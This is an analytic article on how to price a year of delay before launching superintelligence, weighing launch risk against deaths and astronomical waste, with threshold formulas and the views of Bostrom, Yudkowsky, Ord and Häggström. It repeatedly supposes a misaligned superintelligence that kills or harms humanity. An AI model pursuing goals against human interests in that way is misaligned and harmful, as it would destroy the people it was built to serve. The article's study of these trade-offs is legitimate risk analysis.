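# The cost of delaying transformative AI, and whether it amounts to a high discount rate

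## What it means to put a price on a year of delay

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its strongest form is superintelligence, which McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, describes as AI "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Many of the people who expect such systems think they could cure most diseases, slow or reverse ageing and make the world far richer. Many of the same people think the first such system could kill everyone. If a successful arrival would bring very large benefits, something is lost with each year of delay. The cost of delay is the size of that loss, and published views of it differ by many orders of magnitude.

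The size of the loss from delay matters because delay may also make a launch safer. Suppose a developer has a system ready, and launching it today carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Another year of safety work would reduce that to 18 percent, raising the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. Waiting is better only if the year's delay reduces the value of a successful launch by less than about 2.4 percent, so the developer can't make the choice without at least a rough estimate of that reduction.

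### The condition for waiting

The lag, T, is the time between the earliest possible launch of superintelligence and the actual launch. Time spent testing a finished system and time added by slower development count equally. The launch risk, p(T), is the chance that a launch after lag T ends in catastrophe, and the success probability, P(T) = 1 − p(T), is the chance that it goes well. The cost-of-delay rate, c, is the share of the value of a successful launch that the world loses for each year of lag. If c is constant, the value of a successful launch after lag T is V(T) = V(0) × e^(−cT).

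Transformative AI may arrive through a long run of small advances and deployments rather than a single launch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledges this in his working paper on the same decision, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), but thinks the trade-offs carry over from the simpler picture of a single launch.

Two more simplifications keep the algebra short: a failed launch is worth zero, and the years before the launch add nothing worth counting. The best lag is then the one that makes P(T) × V(T) as large as possible. Waiting raises the first factor and shrinks the second. If P′(T) is the speed at which the success probability rises, in probability per year, then P grows by a proportion P′(T)/P(T) a year while V shrinks by a proportion c. The product keeps growing as long as

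P′(T)/P(T) > c

and it stops growing when the two sides are equal. So waiting pays while the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success exceeds the cost-of-delay rate.

The gain from a year of delay should be measured as a proportional increase in the chance of success, but McAleese measures it in percentage points. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and that each year of research on controlling such systems lowers that chance by about one point. The paper therefore recommends delay as long as a year without superintelligence adds less than about one point of risk from other sources. But raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent is a 2 percent gain, and other dangers only matter in the half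 of cases where the launch would have gone well. Delay is therefore justified at first as long as other risks stay below about 2 percent a year. The correction hardly matters for McAleese's first comparison, because asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards together add only about 0.0001 of a point a year, which is ten thousand times smaller than even the one-point threshold.

V(0), the total value of the future, cancels out of the condition, leaving only the two yearly rates. Doubling that value doubles both what a catastrophe would destroy and what a year of delay would lose. The enormous stakes of superintelligence are therefore not, by themselves, an argument for either hurrying or waiting.

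### When to launch

Getting an actual date out of the condition requires an assumption about how launch risk falls. The simplest one, which Bostrom also uses, is that each year of waiting removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If that fraction is g, then p(T) = p(0) × e^(−rT), where r = −ln(1 − g). The quantity r is the rate of safety progress. At any moment waiting then adds r × p a year to the success probability, and the condition for launching becomes

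r × p / (1 − p) = c

which rearranges to

p = c / (c + r).

While launch risk is above this threshold, waiting is better than launching. Launching is best once the risk falls to the threshold, or immediately if the risk starts below it. At the threshold, the odds of catastrophe against success are c to r.

If risk falls by 10 percent a year, so that r is about 0.105, and the cost-of-delay rate c is 0.1 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.105), or a little over 0.9 percent. Someone who accepts these numbers should wait until a launch is more than 99 percent safe, which takes 29 years if the risk starts at 20 percent. Raising c while holding r fixed gives the following results.

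| Cost-of-delay rate, per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 5 months | 9 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 4 years |
| 10% | 49% | none | 3 months |

A higher annual cost of delay, c, means an earlier and riskier launch. Two people who agree on every technical fact about a system, including how dangerous it is today and how fast the danger is falling, can differ by decades over the right launch date because one puts the cost of a year at 0.1 percent and the other at 2.5 percent. The bottom rows follow from the same arithmetic, though they may look reckless. At a cost of 10 percent a year, waiting five years loses about 40 percent of the prize, and no plausible improvement in safety makes up for that unless the starting risk is very high.

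At low values of c, each further tenfold cut adds only about 22 years to the wait, because launch risk, falling 10 percent a year, takes that long to drop tenfold. So even someone who sets c close to zero would not wait for millennia, provided that risk keeps falling at a steady rate, which is a big assumption.

The best wait is shorter when safety progress is slow or fast than when it is moderate. With c at 1 percent and an initial risk of 20 percent, progress of 10 percent a year justifies a wait of 8 years. If progress is only 1 percent a year, waiting reduces the risk too little, so the best choice is to launch at once, at 20 percent risk. If it is 50 percent a year, most of the risk is soon removed, and the best choice is to launch in under 4 years, at a risk of about 1.4 percent.

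Of the two simplifications, ignoring the value of life before the launch changes these figures little if success is very good. Bostrom's basic model includes those years. It assumes an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which makes the cost of delay about 2.5 percent a year. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, his formula puts the threshold at 18.6 percent, compared with 19.2 percent from the short formula. The gap would be wider if a successful launch were only a modest improvement on ordinary life, because the years spent waiting would then be a significant part of what people have to enjoy.

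Assuming that failure has zero value is more contestable. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with human interests, might not kill everybody. If a failed launch kept half the value of a successful one, and lost value with delay at the same rate, the threshold would double. If failure could be worse than extinction, for instance by causing huge suffering, the threshold would drop below c/(c + r). The condition still holds in both cases if "risk" means the expected share of value lost rather than just the chance of failure.

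### What the rate is made of

Several kinds of loss can go into c. People die during the wait whom a successful launch might have saved. The energy of stars goes to waste, on the view that an advanced civilisation would use it. A war or an engineered pandemic could also strike during the wait and prevent the launch from ever happening. This last kind of loss has the form of a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet, and so do the deaths of individuals.

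None of these requires anyone to care less about the future. People often confuse the cost of delay with pure time preference, which economists write as ρ and which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Bostrom's models separate the two by putting the chance that a person will die before a postponed benefit arrives into the mortality rate, so that ρ covers only the tendency to value later years less because they are later. A patient with heart disease may value her eightieth year exactly as much as her fiftieth and still want an operation this month rather than next year, since each month of waiting might kill her. A healthy man who prefers a holiday now to the same holiday next year, and who is certain to live to take either, has pure time preference but no cost of delay in the patient's sense.

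### How the question arose

Early calls to hurry came mostly from fear. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, wanted superintelligence as soon as possible because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world otherwise. Nanotechnology here means machines built molecule by molecule, including weapons and devices that copy themselves without limit. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, not the dates he considered most likely.

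In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, a post to the Extropians mailing list for people interested in radical technological change, den Otter (1999) quotes Yudkowsky as giving humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI and expected nanotechnological war before 2015, so on his central guesses the war would come first. He also wrote that from an altruistic point of view he did not care whether the singularity came now or in ten thousand years, and that he was in a rush only because delay gave humanity more time to wipe itself out.

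Den Otter drew the opposite conclusion: a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until they could become superintelligent themselves. Den Otter's practical advice was to leave for Mars. Yudkowsky (1999), replying under the same title, called this impractical and argued that delay greatly raised the probability of "a killing war". Yudkowsky thought the best course was to create a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

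That last phrase follows from the threshold formula, given what Yudkowsky then believed. A 70 percent chance of doom spread evenly over the sixteen years to 2015 gives a hazard rate of about 7.5 percent a year. This estimate of c is crude, since his figure combines all causes of failure, but it is very high. Even with safety progress of 10 percent a year, it would justify launching at a risk of about 42 percent. And Yudkowsky did not then believe in safety progress. In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed opinions he had changed, including whether making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort, on which he had moved from no to yes. With r at zero, the threshold c/(c + r) equals one, and any launch with some chance of success beats waiting.

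In the 2001 message, Yudkowsky named ending the deaths of 150,000 people a day, or about 55 million a year, as one of the main moral reasons for the singularity, and said he had never wavered on this. Those deaths are plainly a cost of waiting, which is hard to reconcile with the remark about ten thousand years. He was probably sincere in both, with the deaths being a reason to want superintelligence at all and nanotechnology being the basis of the 1999 case for speed. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier obsolete. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI, which shows how far the recommended date can move when a person's estimates of danger change.

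Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* made the loss from waiting a subject in its own right and concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Interest revived in 2025 and 2026, as the choice began to look practical. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom argues against the call for a ban, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Others want more time, including six researchers whose new essay Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July 2026. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Larsen said their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of one. Nine extra years would lose less than 1 percent of the prize at c = 0.1 percent and about a fifth at c = 2.5 percent.

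Researchers have derived the rate in four ways. On the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides, the rate depends on how many people die during the wait, and it is high. On the impersonal view, which counts all possible future lives, including those that depend on today's choices, a year is such a small part of the long future that the rate is almost zero. Binder's 2021 model sets the rate equal to the yearly risk that some other catastrophe ends humanity before the launch. Economists such as Charles Jones derive it from growth and risk aversion, by asking how much extra income is worth to people who are already well off and might die in getting it.

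## The view that delay is very costly to people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. If a successful superintelligence would have cured what killed them, the people who die during each year of delay lose everything they stood to gain from it. On the person-affecting view, these losses are most of the harm of waiting, and the cost-of-delay rate is roughly the share of living people who die in a year. The time new cures would take to reach everyone matters little, because launching a year later delays the whole rollout by a year.

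Bostrom makes the fullest case for this view in his 2026 paper. In the comments on the version he posted to the forum LessWrong, he added that he does not hold the view all things considered, but thinks of it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of the race to superintelligence often liken it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player could stay healthy by putting the gun down. Bostrom objects that people now alive have no such safe option, since all of them will die without some radical change in medicine. He compares their situation to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, she might live for several more months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day. The operation could kill her, but if it works she gets many more years in better health. When to operate depends on how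 fast the danger is growing and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

His first calculation compares launching at once with never launching. The 40 years of remaining life without superintelligence are roughly world life expectancy at birth, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years with it assume that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, since 1 / 0.0007 is about 1,400. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

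(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The exact length of the longer life matters less than whether medicine defeats ageing at all and who gets the treatment. If success only raised the average remaining life to 60 years, the limit would drop to 33 percent. One commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77 percent.

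The limit on acceptable risk is as high as 97 percent only because the alternative is never launching. Once a later and safer launch is possible, it becomes worth waiting to avoid much lower risks.

### The best date for a launch

The timing model gives everyone the same constant chance of dying before the launch, m0 = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch the chance falls to m1 = 1/1,400. Launch risk p(T) falls at the rate of safety progress, r, as before. The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if the launch comes after lag T, is then

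E(T) = (1 − e^(−m0T)) / m0 + e^(−m0T) × (1 − p(T)) / m1

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, consider what a little more waiting does for someone who is still alive, measured per year. The person gets a year of ordinary life. Safety work adds r × p to the chance of success, which is worth r × p / m1 years. But the person may also die, with probability m0, and so lose a prize worth (1 − p) / m1 years. Waiting stops paying when the gains equal the loss:

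1 + r × p / m1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch,

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

and the time it takes to get there from a starting risk of p(0):

T = (1/r) × ln[ p(0) × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

The threshold is again c / (c + r), where c is the death rate, with a small correction for the years people live before the launch.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. About 21 percent of the people alive at the start die during that wait, but it still raises average remaining life, measured from the start, from 700 years to about 910, because the survivors face a much lower risk. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The table gives Bostrom's results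 for other cases.

| Safety progress, per year | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years where the table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found this misprint, and the formula confirms that 31 is correct. The 1,400-year lifespan is arbitrary, as other commenters said, but it barely affects the dates. Even a lifespan of a billion years would raise the threshold at 10 percent progress by less than one percentage point.

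### Risk aversion and priority to the worse off

The basic model treats 1,400 years of life as worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Few people value life that way, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He therefore makes the value of x years of life proportional to x^(1 − γ), where γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. Estimates from health economics run from about 0.15 to 0.35, and he takes 0.26 as typical. With that value, doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as good, so a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of winning to take the bet. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, and the highest acceptable risk of death from launching now rather than never falls from 97 to 93 percent.

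The effect of risk aversion on timing is also modest. He tests it in a version of the model that discounts later years by 3 percent and makes life after success twice as good. With safety progress of 10 percent a year and a starting risk of 50 percent, risk aversion lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about a year. The change is small because success is still worth many times an ordinary life, and once it is worth that much, the best wait depends almost entirely on the yearly rates. Health economists usually study spans of years or decades, though, so applying their estimates to 1,400 years is a guess.

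People who are old, sick or poor also have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose if it fails and may not live to see a later one. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off, will therefore tend to favour an earlier launch than someone who counts everyone's years equally. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, so the younger populations of poor countries do not reverse this.

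The prioritarian argument depends on treating the old as badly off, but one could instead hold that they are well off because they have already had more life. Bostrom rejects this view with a case in which two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it merely for having lived less so far.

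A more serious rival is what he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it adds little. On this view the best launch date is significantly later, because an early launch would make the young risk a normal lifespan for extra years of little value. He answers that living to a great age seems worth little now because it usually brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would relieve. Even now, old people often value their remaining time highly. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

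### How many people die in a year

The model's death rate doesn't match the death toll that motivates the model. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, a rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day. That is more than three times the real number, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of the population.

The gap arises because Bostrom uses life expectancy to estimate the risk of dying, as if that risk were the same at every age. The risk actually stays low for decades and then climbs steeply. The average person has about 40 years left but is very unlikely to die this year.

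For a launch soon, the lower figure is the right one, because the argument about waiting a little longer used only the chance of dying during that extra time. So the threshold formula still holds when the death rate changes over time, provided that m0 is the rate at launch and every survivor gets the same 1,400 years regardless of age. With m0 at 0.76 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.0069 / 0.113, or about 6 percent. Bostrom does not make this calculation, and nobody in the comment thread under his paper seems to have made it either.

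The table shows how much depends on it.

| Death rate at launch, per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76% (today's) | 6.1% | 11 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 8.0% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 1.5% | 11.9% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's) | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |

The lower rows matter because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. It must eventually pass 2.5 percent, since at a constant 0.76 percent they would have 132 years left on average instead of 40. For a launch many decades away, Bostrom's figure may be too low. But over the next ten or twenty years the rate should stay well below it. Even if the death rate doubled by the time of the launch, a starting risk of 20 percent would justify waiting about five years. Anyone deciding ten years from now would probably also count the children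 born in the meantime, most of whom would be at little risk of dying, and this would hold down the average death rate.

The surgery comparison fits some people much better than others. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, has a personal threshold of about 32 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in the same country already has the death rate that the model assumes after success, so her threshold is zero and haste adds nothing to her lifespan until she is older. The average living person is more like a patient with a slow disease, who has time to find a better surgeon, than a heart patient with months to live.

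Giving priority to the worse off closes part of the gap. If the interests of people close to death counted double, the effective death rate would at most double, to about 1.5 percent, and the threshold would rise to no more than about 12 percent.

### Barnett's case for the living

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who favours faster AI development, goes further in a comment under Bostrom's paper. He thinks we should usually act for the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that a pause would probably do them grave harm by delaying medical progress. He also objects to the argument that the interests of future people settle the matter because there could be so many of them. If more than 10^23 possible people each carry significant moral weight, he argues, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing. He calls this stance ghastly and says he would reject it even if AI were more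 dangerous than he believes.

Another commenter objected to the word "harm", arguing that a factory whose fumes give people cancer harms them, but a scientist who retires a year before discovering the cure does not. Barnett replied that a government-imposed pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because it forcibly stops people who want to continue. The distinction matters for who is to blame for the deaths and perhaps for how strong a justification a pause needs. It doesn't change how many people die during the wait, so it doesn't affect the cost-of-delay rate.

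Barnett admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. At today's death rate, and if safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the living gain from an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 6 percent. Someone who puts it at 2 percent can therefore argue for haste on their behalf, but someone who puts it at 20 percent should want to wait for years, even if they give future generations no weight. If safety research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the threshold rises to 39 percent.

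### Gambling with other people's lives

Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter objects by imagining a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. Measured by average life expectancy, this outcome is exactly as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, and slightly better than never launching the superintelligence. Almost everyone would find it monstrous. The commenter thinks the all-or-nothing gamble is even worse, because the survivors in the first case could at least have descendants.

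The 97 percent figure is the level of risk below which life expectancy rises in a model that ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years, and Bostrom answered that he never meant it as an acceptable risk. He also thought there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. And people may care about both how unequal the outcome is and whether everyone had the same chance beforehand.

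The commenter replied that the timing models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety progress is 5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The commenter objected that killing a third of humanity so that the rest can live longer is still horrible.

The objection shows that life expectancy alone can't settle the question, but the comparison between the two deals proves less than it seems to. An operation with a 3 percent death rate, performed on a million patients, will kill about 30,000 of them, yet nobody calls the surgeons murderers, because each patient expected to benefit and agreed to the risk. A launch of superintelligence could also offer everyone an expected benefit, but it would impose the risk on people who never agreed to it.

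In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the lack of consent central to his criticism, and finds it shocking that Bostrom does not mention the subject. Häggström wants the approval of a solid majority of the world's population, but wouldn't insist that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Replying to a similar point in the comment thread, Bostrom said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever ends up deciding about AI. But people who refuse AI, unlike patients who refuse surgery, would still be subjected to it if others went ahead.

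Häggström also doubts that most people want what the model assumes they want. He writes that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, let alone 20 or 95 percent, and would more likely find the question absurd. He cites no survey, but the guess is plausible, and it conflicts with the estimates from health economics. With a curvature of 0.26, someone who has 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 91 percent for another 1,000 years. Either people's first answers are badly confused or the estimates don't apply to gains that large. Häggström thinks that overriding such preferences for people's own good would be paternalism he can't support.

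Häggström's last complaint is that the paper's disclaimers let Bostrom answer critics who call its conclusion reckless by saying that he was only following the person-affecting view to see where it led. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, meaning a retreat from a bold claim to a modest one under pressure. The paper does state that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. When a commenter predicted that people would quote it as if it did, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström also notes that in some cases the paper favours launching immediately at a risk of 95 percent, but in the basic model this happens only if safety work makes no progress. With progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait from the same starting point is more than 15 years.

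### Other ways to save the living

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their book. They want the benefits of superintelligence eventually and accept that, if a launch were safe, delaying it would lead to more deaths. But they point out that a rogue superintelligence would kill the same sick and dying people that an early launch is supposed to save. They think those people have better odds with ordinary medical research, narrow AI systems built to speed it up, and brain preservation, which would store the brains of the dead until medicine can revive them.

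The charge of a false dichotomy applies to the 97 percent calculation, which compares only launching now with never launching, but not to the timing model, which compares every possible launch date. In that model, the best wait is long for anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. If the starting risk is 99 percent, it is 16 years with safety progress of 10 percent a year, 36 years with 1 percent and 58 years with 0.1 percent. With no progress, the best choice is never to launch. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence would be, and much less about how to count the lives lost by waiting.

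Each of the alternatives they list would lower the number of people who die during the wait. Anti-ageing medicine would lower it the most. Bostrom gives the example of becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a very safe launch would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than 10 years does now. If medicine brought the death rate down to 1 in 1,400, the threshold in the basic model would be zero, and people now alive would gain no years of life by accepting any risk that further work could remove. In versions of the model where success also makes life better, launching before the risk is gone can still be worthwhile.

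Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall much in the years just before superintelligence, since new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. One commenter complained that he models the pace of safety work in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough that would lower death rates. The complaint is fair, because by his own account such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait as soon as people expected it.

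Brain preservation works in a similar way. A person preserved at death and revived later loses little from the delay. If half of dying people chose preservation and doctors could eventually revive half of those, the effective death rate would fall by a quarter, and the threshold at today's rate would drop from about 6 percent to 4.5 percent. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that present methods already preserve enough of the brain. But hardly anyone signs up, so for now preservation does almost nothing to reduce the harm from delay.

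### Children and posterity

Existing people also care about others. A grandmother who would herself do best with an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. Bostrom thinks such ties roughly cancel out, because younger people also have parents and grandparents they want to save. That answer covers only relatives who are already alive and, as Häggström objects, leaves out anyone who cares about later generations.

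The main dispute in the thread under Bostrom's paper was over how much people care about future generations. One commenter argued that almost nobody is indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life first, and that any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe. A defender of the person-affecting view pointed to people's behaviour: birth rates are falling around the world, and concern about the climate keeps losing to the demand for cheap fuel. The defender also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend far more on amenities for present citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate.

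Even weak concern for posterity makes the best launch date much later. A commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, by which time the launch risk would have fallen to about 6 percent.

If the death rate stays at its real value of 0.76 percent, waiting 11 years raises the average remaining life of people now alive from 1,120 years to about 1,217 in the corrected model, an increase of almost a tenth. In the original model, the same delay reduces their life expectancy by a tenth.

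### What a day is worth

A rough estimate that circulates among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited money, makes delay look like a bargain. It uses the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that an extra $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, which is $10,000 a life, or very roughly $0.50 for each day of life. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, postponing it by a day gives each of about 10 billion people a 10 percent chance of living one more day. That is a billion expected days of life, worth about $0.5 billion.

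The estimate leaves out the benefit that matters most to Bostrom, which is that success would have saved the 170,000 people who die during the extra day. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the chance of success is 90 percent, so the expected loss is 153,000 lives. At $10,000 each, those lives are worth about $1.5 billion, three times the gain. Measured in days of life instead, the loss is larger than the gain if success would give each of these people more than about 18 extra years. With 1,400 extra years each, the loss is close to $40 billion.

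But the estimate also leaves out the benefit of safety work. If that work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, one day of it lowers a 10 percent risk by about 0.003 percentage points. Among 8.2 billion people, that saves an expected 237,000 lives, more than the 153,000 lost by waiting. If the risk is 5 percent, a day of safety work saves only about 118,000 lives, fewer than the roughly 162,000 lost by waiting.

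## The view that a year of delay costs almost nothing beside the long future

On the impersonal view, the people who die during a year of waiting are a small part of the loss. The larger part is everyone who could have lived in that year if civilisation had already spread to other stars. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people that is. They are a very small share of everyone who could live in the billions of years ahead, although the number is so large that it looks like a reason for the greatest possible haste.

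### Lives lost per second

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. Bostrom asks how many lives they could support if an advanced civilisation used their energy to run computers, on the assumption that a detailed enough simulation of a person would have experiences like ours. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. A computer drawing on one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17. The supercluster could therefore run

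10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

human minds at the same time. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second.

Someone who doubts that computers can have experiences can count only biological humans. With 10 billion people living around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion lives. Bostrom cares less about the exact figures than about how large even the cautious estimate is.

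These losses matter in proportion to the number of lives involved only if the lives are worth living, their value adds up, and a life counts the same whenever it takes place. Utilitarians usually accept all three conditions, and someone who values friendship or beauty as well as happiness could accept them too.

### From an enormous number to a tiny rate

The cost-of-delay rate is still tiny, because the total is far larger than the loss. If civilisation filled the supercluster for a billion years, 10^45 people would live there. A year of delay loses 10^36 of those lives, or one in a billion. One extra percentage point of extinction risk loses 10^43 lives in expectation, as many as 10 million years of delay.

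Bostrom writes that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If success is otherwise close to certain, one percentage point raises the expected value of the future by about 1 percent. Dividing 0.01 by 10 million puts c, the share of that value lost per year of delay, below one in a billion. Each year 0.76 percent of living people die, a share more than seven million times larger.

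If c is one in a billion and safety progress r is 10 percent a year, the launch threshold c/(c + r) is about one in 100 million. A starting risk of 20 percent takes 160 years to fall that far, and a starting risk of 50 percent takes 169. Far slower progress could still justify waiting. When the launch risk is 20 percent, another year of delay is worthwhile if it removes as little as one part in 250 million of that risk.

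Bostrom's advice to utilitarians is therefore "Minimize existential risk!", which he calls their priority number one, two, three and four. This advice can favour speed over waiting if delay exposes humanity to other catastrophes. The rate of one in a billion leaves out that risk because it covers only the resources that go unused.

### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

Bostrom gives only an upper limit on the rate, but the philosopher Toby Ord calculated one part of the loss directly in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). The expansion of space is accelerating, so distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to reach them. Even light sent now could not reach galaxies more than 16.5 billion light years away. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts this boundary in the same place.

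About 20 billion galaxies lie inside the boundary, which has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. That radius shrinks by one light year each year, measured with the expansion of the universe factored out. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is 3 / 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies move out of reach every year.

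The table gives his figures for longer delays. The last column adds how much a delay would have to raise the chance of success, starting from 80 percent, to make up for the galaxies lost.

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Rise in success probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.016 points |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.16 points |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.6 points |
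| 1 billion years | 20% | 20 points |
| 10 billion years | 80% | impossible |

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that the share of reachable galaxies lost to delay is what matters, though he admits that losing whole galaxies might seem to call for "a desperate rush" to develop intergalactic travel. This share is nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2 to 100 percent of the speed of light, because slower ships can reach fewer galaxies to begin with.

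The other part of the loss is the fuel that stars burn during the delay. This is also small. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, whereas dropping matter into black holes would release 5.7 percent, so a civilisation that could do this would lose little of its usable energy to starlight. It might also save its energy for hundreds of billions of years, because computing takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, although other researchers question that strategy. If it did wait, counting lives lost per second would exaggerate the loss, because the energy would still be available to support those lives later.

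The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, reaches a similar figure using a simpler argument from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its resources are unlikely to be decaying by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. At that rate, a decade of delay loses a billionth of the total. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times as much.

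These estimates depend on cosmology that could change. Ord assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could eventually reach, and delay would cost even less. If dark energy grew stronger, it could tear everything apart at a fixed date, and each year would be a larger share of the time left. But even if that date were only a million years away, a year would be one millionth of the time left.

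### Arriving earlier, lasting longer, being better

The small rate also follows from a more general argument that doesn't depend on galaxies. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve, v(t), whose height is the value humanity produces per year. If humanity lasts another τ years and produces an average of v̄ per year, the total value of the future is v̄ × τ.

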